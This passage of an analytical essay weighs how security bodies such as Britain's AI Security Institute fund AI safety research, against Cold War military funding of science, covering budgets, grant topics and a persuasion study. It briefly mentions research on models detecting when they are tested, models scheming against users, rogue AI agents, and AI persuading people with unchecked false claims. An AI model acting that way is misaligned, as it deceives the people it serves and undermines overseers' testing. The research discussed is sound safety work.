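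| CAISI | $10 million | $15 million | Congressional funding, without and with the loan |
| AI companies | $300 million | $1 billion | 300 to 1,000 safety staff at $1 million each |
| Philanthropy | $100 million | $300 million | Rough assumption |

The cost per person is loosely based on AISI, which has over 100 technical staff and so spends at most $900,000 on each, including grants and computing. Companies usually pay more. As a reference point for philanthropy, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical safety proposals in 2025.

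The two security institutes account for between about 6 percent of the total ($90 million of $1.39 billion) and about 21 percent ($105 million of $505 million). The midpoints of the two dollar ranges give about 10 percent. These figures probably overstate the institutes' share of research, because their budgets also cover routine testing and administration.

The estimate leaves out military and intelligence agencies. If DARPA, IARPA and similar agencies spent another $100 million a year on work that counts as AI safety, the range would rise to between 13 and 34 percent. Separately, if the British government spread AISI's extra £120 million over three years, that would add about $54 million a year and put the two civilian institutes' share between 10 and 28 percent.

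The biggest uncertainty is how much companies spend on safety research. They don't report it in a common form, and the same engineer may make a model both safer and more useful to customers. Counting only research that wouldn't help sell a product could greatly reduce the companies' total.

For university researchers, governments' share of the grant money they can apply for is a more useful figure. Without OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project's first round comes to about £21.4 million, or $29 million. If governments provided all of that for a single year, it would be between 9 and 21 percent of the combined total for the Alignment Project and philanthropy. The real share is probably lower, because other companies and donors also contributed and some grants may last longer than a year.

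## What does the record predict for AI safety research funded by security bodies?

Security bodies pay for a much smaller share of AI safety research than the armed services paid of post-war physics, so any effect on the research agenda should be smaller and harder to detect. The Cold War record still supports six predictions, and evidence could count against each of them:

| Prediction | Historical basis | What would count against it |
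|---|---|---|
| Topics near the funder's mission, such as cyber attack and biological weapons, grow fastest | The Navy enlarged physical oceanography much more than marine biology | Grants on distant topics grow as fast or faster |
| Researchers reword projects to fit | Relevance statements in 1970 | First drafts, funded proposals and final papers describe the work in the same terms |
| Cuts fall on the work furthest from the mission | The Air Force dropped nuclear physics and the Navy dropped particle physics | Cuts fall evenly, or on security topics first |
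| Findings about the funder's own use of AI are the least likely to be funded or published | Tamplin lost his staff, and Sandia's warnings about bombs stayed secret | A security body publishes criticism of AI that its own government uses for defence, spying or policing |
| Control of model access adds influence beyond the grants | The Navy's ships and ARPA's computers | Researchers without the funder's help can study the same models equally well |
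| The effect grows with the funder's share of the field | Physicists in 1954 had few other funders, while medical researchers have many | Small funders change a field's topics as much as dominant ones do |

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), because it gives grants and names the recipients. AISI is a civilian institute, so this evidence may not apply to DARPA or an intelligence agency.

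### Twenty grants sorted by topic

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects that won up to £200,000 each to study how AI could disrupt the wider systems that people depend on. It also describes seven areas of work. Sorting the projects into those areas by title gives these shares:

| Area | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors, such as medicine, finance, law and transport | 7 | 35% |
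| Workers and operators | 3 | 15% |
| Security of AI systems and networks | 3 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 10% |
| Privacy | 2 | 10% |
| How AI agents interact | 2 | 10% |
| Safer decisions by AI | 1 | 5% |

A few titles could fit two areas, and two of the seven in the largest group are hard to place in any. But no title mentions cyber attack or biological weapons. A broader definition of security topics would include the three projects on securing AI systems and one on disinformation during security incidents, bringing the share to 20 percent.

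AISI made the final decision on these grants, choosing 20 winners after more than 150 outside reviewers had cut over 300 applications to 82 and an expert panel had assessed those. It could have picked the applications closest to national security, but apparently didn't. The topics of the 62 applications that the panel assessed but AISI didn't fund would be much better evidence of its preferences than the list of winners is.

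A list of grants from a different kind of funder looks more like what the Cold War record would suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 projects that shared more than $5 million from AI companies and philanthropists, with no security body among the fund's backers. Four titles mention biological threats or cybersecurity, and a fifth project belongs to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Biology and cyber projects therefore make up at least 45 percent of the list, and 64 percent if we include two more that are probably about industrial control systems and laboratory biology.

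The difference probably comes more from the calls for proposals than from the funders' missions. The companies' fund asked for work on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity, while AISI's programme asked for work on society's resilience. AISI's programme began in 2024, when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the grants would cover risks such as deepfakes and cyber attacks, as well as ways to use AI to raise productivity.

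Funding calls written after the name change are a better test. The first was the £5 million Challenge Fund of March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described it as covering areas critical to national security, which fits the prediction. But four months later AISI launched the Alignment Project, which grew to £27 million. Alignment accounts for two-thirds of the total announced for the three programmes (£8.5 million, £5 million and £27 million).

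Part of that money came from OpenAI and other outside partners, and the fund grew by £12 million between its launch and February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winning projects have little to do with weapons. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens if a system deliberately forgets things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, want to make the results of training a model easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

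The AI Security Institute (AISI) was steering the field towards its own staff's scientific opinions. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, posted on a forum popular with alignment researchers, the staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". In this they were much like the programme officers at ONR and the Air Force who felt loyal to their disciplines. This approach also carries the risk that came with ARPA's trust in a few AI laboratories. Bengio is one of AISI's outside advisers on the Alignment Project's direction, and his organisation won one of the project's grants. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so he may have had no say in the decision on his organisation's proposal.

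The prediction fits the government's whole budget better. Of the £415 million that techUK counted for AI security in October 2026, £235 million, or 57 percent, went to biosecurity and the search for weaknesses in computer systems, though much of that money isn't for AI safety research. So security topics are getting the most new money overall, but the published grants don't show them displacing other AI safety research.

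### The persuasion study

AISI's research has also gone beyond weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. AISI funded the study and employs five of its eight authors, three of whom also work at Oxford.

In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved participants' ratings 4.6 points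 further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

The debaters then practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI's messages as short and as slow as the debaters' own, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

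In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect was too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, so the study is weak evidence about persuasion among friends or face to face.

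This study is good evidence against a narrow agenda. The experiments began in October 2025, eight months after AISI changed its name, so they were not simply left over from its earlier programme. The results are awkward for the companies whose models were tested. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive AI could increase the influence of those who already have the most resources, including nation states. But persuasion is closer to a security mission than workplace training or privacy is, because hostile governments could use it in influence campaigns, so an intelligence agency might well have wanted the same study.

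### Do researchers reword their projects?

Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund have good reason to adapt to its terms. The institute says that research must fit its remit and that proposals must be for work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants therefore have to argue that the money will change what they do, even if it won't.

The Alignment Project's application guidance gives shortlisted applicants four weeks to revise their plans with a sponsor from the AI Security Institute, twice as long as the Challenge Fund usually allows. In the first round, staff helped 101 applicants improve their budgets, timetables and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI, and 60 of those applicants won grants.

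Some of the funder's language has spread. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the project, defines the aims of alignment with the phrase "our collective security", which also appears in the AI Security Institute's call for proposals. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, said in its grant announcement that the work would contribute directly to the project's main priorities. Its researchers will study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

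None of this shows that anyone changed a project. Alignment researchers already wanted to know whether models behave differently under test, and the question is close to AISI's main job of testing models. Kolter and the ELLIS researchers may have used the funder's words for work they had already planned, as many scientists did in 1970. AISI's files should hold both the first expressions of interest and the revised applications. Comparing them would give the best evidence of whether applicants changed only their wording or also their methods or subjects.

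Winners may also change their plans later. AISI pays them only after they report on milestones, so a team that finds a more interesting question halfway through has to persuade the institute to accept the new question.

### What has AISI cut?

AISI's budget has been growing, so it has had little reason to cut anything. But when it changed its name, it dropped bias and freedom of speech, which were among its subjects furthest from national security. This is the clearest support for the prediction, although ministers made the choice for political reasons, not to save money.

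The Alignment Project is a less certain case. In February 2026 the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants. The AI Security Institute later decided that a second round was unlikely that year, but gave no reason. Meanwhile, biosecurity and cyber defence received large sums in the October budget.

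If alignment grants never resume while the security programmes grow, this will look like the Navy's treatment of particle physics. But the government also promised AISI another £120 million in the October budget, and the institute says it will offer other academic grants. It may need time to manage the 60 projects it has, since its staff advise researchers throughout a grant. AISI's choices when it has to save money will be a better test of the comparison.

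The programme on society's resilience has not reopened either. Ministers announced up to £8.5 million for it, but its 20 grants of at most £200,000 each total no more than £4 million. Ministers had said the best projects might receive more later, so some of the remaining money could have gone to them.

### Research on the government's own AI

Some of the 20 resilience grants fund work on how public bodies use AI. One project is about local government, another is about AI in judges' decisions, and a third involves the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. AISI was evidently willing to fund research that might embarrass parts of the British state, but none of the titles mentions the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or the police.

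*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that such research is rare partly because companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can examine neither. The paper describes Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments, which has said little about how it will conduct tests. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and their account of how Israel has used AI to choose targets in Gaza relies heavily on journalists' reporting.

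Officials sometimes criticise military AI in public. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have built-in security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations. However, this was a warning about products the Navy might use, not a study of a system in service.

The prediction has held so far, but it is easy to satisfy. If a defence ministry tested one of its own systems and classified the results, outsiders could not distinguish it from a ministry that had never tested the system. Only a published evaluation that finds serious faults in a system already in use could clearly count against the prediction. In America the restriction also covers companies' models, since in June 2026 the administration stopped the government's testing centre, CAISI, from publishing its assessments of them.

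### Access to models and data

AISI's best-known study, its persuasion experiments, used models that companies were already selling, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A university team with enough money could have done the same work. The study also needed nearly 7,000 participants, canvassers paid £140 an hour and engineers to build the platform, all of which were harder to get than the models. It therefore doesn't show that access gave AISI extra influence, though it is a likely place for such influence to appear.

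AISI's control over the data may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, 24 sample conversations and the measurements they made from the rest. AISI's policy bars it from sharing the nearly 19,000 other conversations, because many contain personal information and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. These reasons are sensible, but they mean an outsider can repeat the statistics and can't read the conversations to look for another explanation, such as the tone of the messages. Anyone who wants to do that has to work with AISI or run new experiments.

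Access to unreleased models probably adds to AISI's influence, but only as far as the companies allow. The Navy owned or paid for the ships that oceanographers needed, whereas AISI depends on companies to grant it access, which it can then share with a few outside researchers.

### How large is the funder's share?

The British and American institutes probably account for 6 to 21 percent of spending on AI safety. Myers found that medical researchers, who had many other sources of funding, needed a lot of money to change subject. The two institutes should therefore find it hard to change what AI safety researchers as a whole work on.

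This may not be true of alignment researchers in universities. When the Alignment Project began with £15 million, or about $20 million, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with around $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area. On those figures, the new fund would supply more than 60 percent of their combined funding. The share falls to a third if we instead use the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call for technical safety research. Either way, the fund matters much more to these academics than to the field as a whole.

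The funder received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and fewer than 8 percent of applicants won funding. Researchers who face these odds and have few other places to apply are likely to study the funder's list of interests carefully.

No one seems to have measured whether researchers have changed subject. AISI made this fairly easy to check by publishing a list of areas it considers underrated in July 2025. If the funder's share of research funding matters, university researchers should increase their output in those areas more than company researchers, who don't need the grants. If both groups shift equally, the cause is more likely to be a change of scientific opinion. Research takes time to publish, so the end of 2026 is early to look.

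### Does a security framing narrow the field?

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have weakened the standards engineers use to judge whether a system is safe enough for military use. This differs from the usual complaint, which is about narrow topics.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a technology. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular job, stays below the limit. In one common scheme, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

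AI companies mostly test general abilities instead, or ask people to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such tests can't show whether a model is safe enough to help choose targets, because the tests set no limit and don't examine a particular use. They say that talk of an arms race with China and of AI threatening human existence makes the weaker tests look acceptable, and that AISI and other government bodies have taken this approach. They also object to putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, because a military system that fails unpredictably endangers its own side.

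The April 2025 paper makes a strong point about limits. The Alignment Project asks how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things but sets no acceptable rate of failure, so it is hard to say when the research has succeeded. However, the paper oversimplifies the history. It credits safety limits in the United States largely to democratic debate, but officials set the 1968 standard for nuclear weapons in secret, and the Air Force kept bombs that failed it on alert until 1990. The paper also treats the danger of AI systems acting on their own as speculative, which was easier to defend when it was written than in October 2026, when the British government set aside £40 million for a unit to respond to rogue AI agents.

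Defenders of security bodies' role cite their money, expertise and influence over companies. When the Alignment Project began, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" to keep up with AI, Transformer reported. Government money can speed up research quickly, as the Pentagon's did in seismology. AISI's technical staff, some of them from the leading AI companies, can also help academics design experiments, and companies let AISI's staff test models before release.

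Security experts may also bring a useful habit of assuming that someone clever will attack the systems they design. Half of the Alignment Project's programme applies this assumption to AI itself and covers how to stay safe if a model is trying to do harm. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advises the project, argues that AI needs provable guarantees because it is an attractive target for attackers. On this view, security and alignment need some of the same research.

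All of these people work for the fund or advise it, so their support is not surprising. The 60 alignment grants are better evidence for their view than their statements, because they show that a body with "security" in its name can fund mathematics and economics with no obvious link to weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint still stands, because it concerns the standard of proof, not the choice of subject.

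### When companies own the models

The Cold War comparison is weakest where companies are involved. The AEC made the bombs whose effects Gofman and Tamplin studied, so their findings embarrassed the agency that paid them. AISI doesn't make AI models, so if one of its grant-holders finds a serious fault in one, the finding mainly embarrasses the company that made it and counts as a success for AISI. AISI is therefore less likely than the AEC to punish an unwelcome result, except when the finding concerns the government's own use of AI or threatens an industry that ministers want to attract. The AEC is a closer match for the Pentagon, which both buys AI and pays for research on its reliability.

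Companies have their own interests in safety research. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project's backers, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, said that the field needs independent teams to test different approaches, Computer Weekly reported. This is a reasonable case for outside research, and a company also gains if academics solve a problem that worries its customers. It has less to gain from studies of whether it releases models too early. The companies' joint fund gave at least five of the 11 grants in its later round to work on biology and cyber threats, many of which involve someone else misusing a model. It also paid for work on detecting models that scheme against their users, so the companies did not entirely avoid faults in their own products.

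A company can also influence research without giving a grant, by deciding who gets access to an unreleased model and by changing or withdrawing a released one before anyone repeats an experiment on it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry about persuasion, that the firms that build models can choose which positions the models argue for. A security institute with access and legal backing could limit this power, but AISI depends on the companies' cooperation.

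Researchers who dislike a security body's priorities can often take a job at a company, which few university physicists could do in 1954 without leaving basic research. Alignment research could therefore survive a cut in government funding, much as statistical speech recognition survived at IBM after DARPA withdrew. But companies would then have more control over what the researchers studied and how much they could publish.
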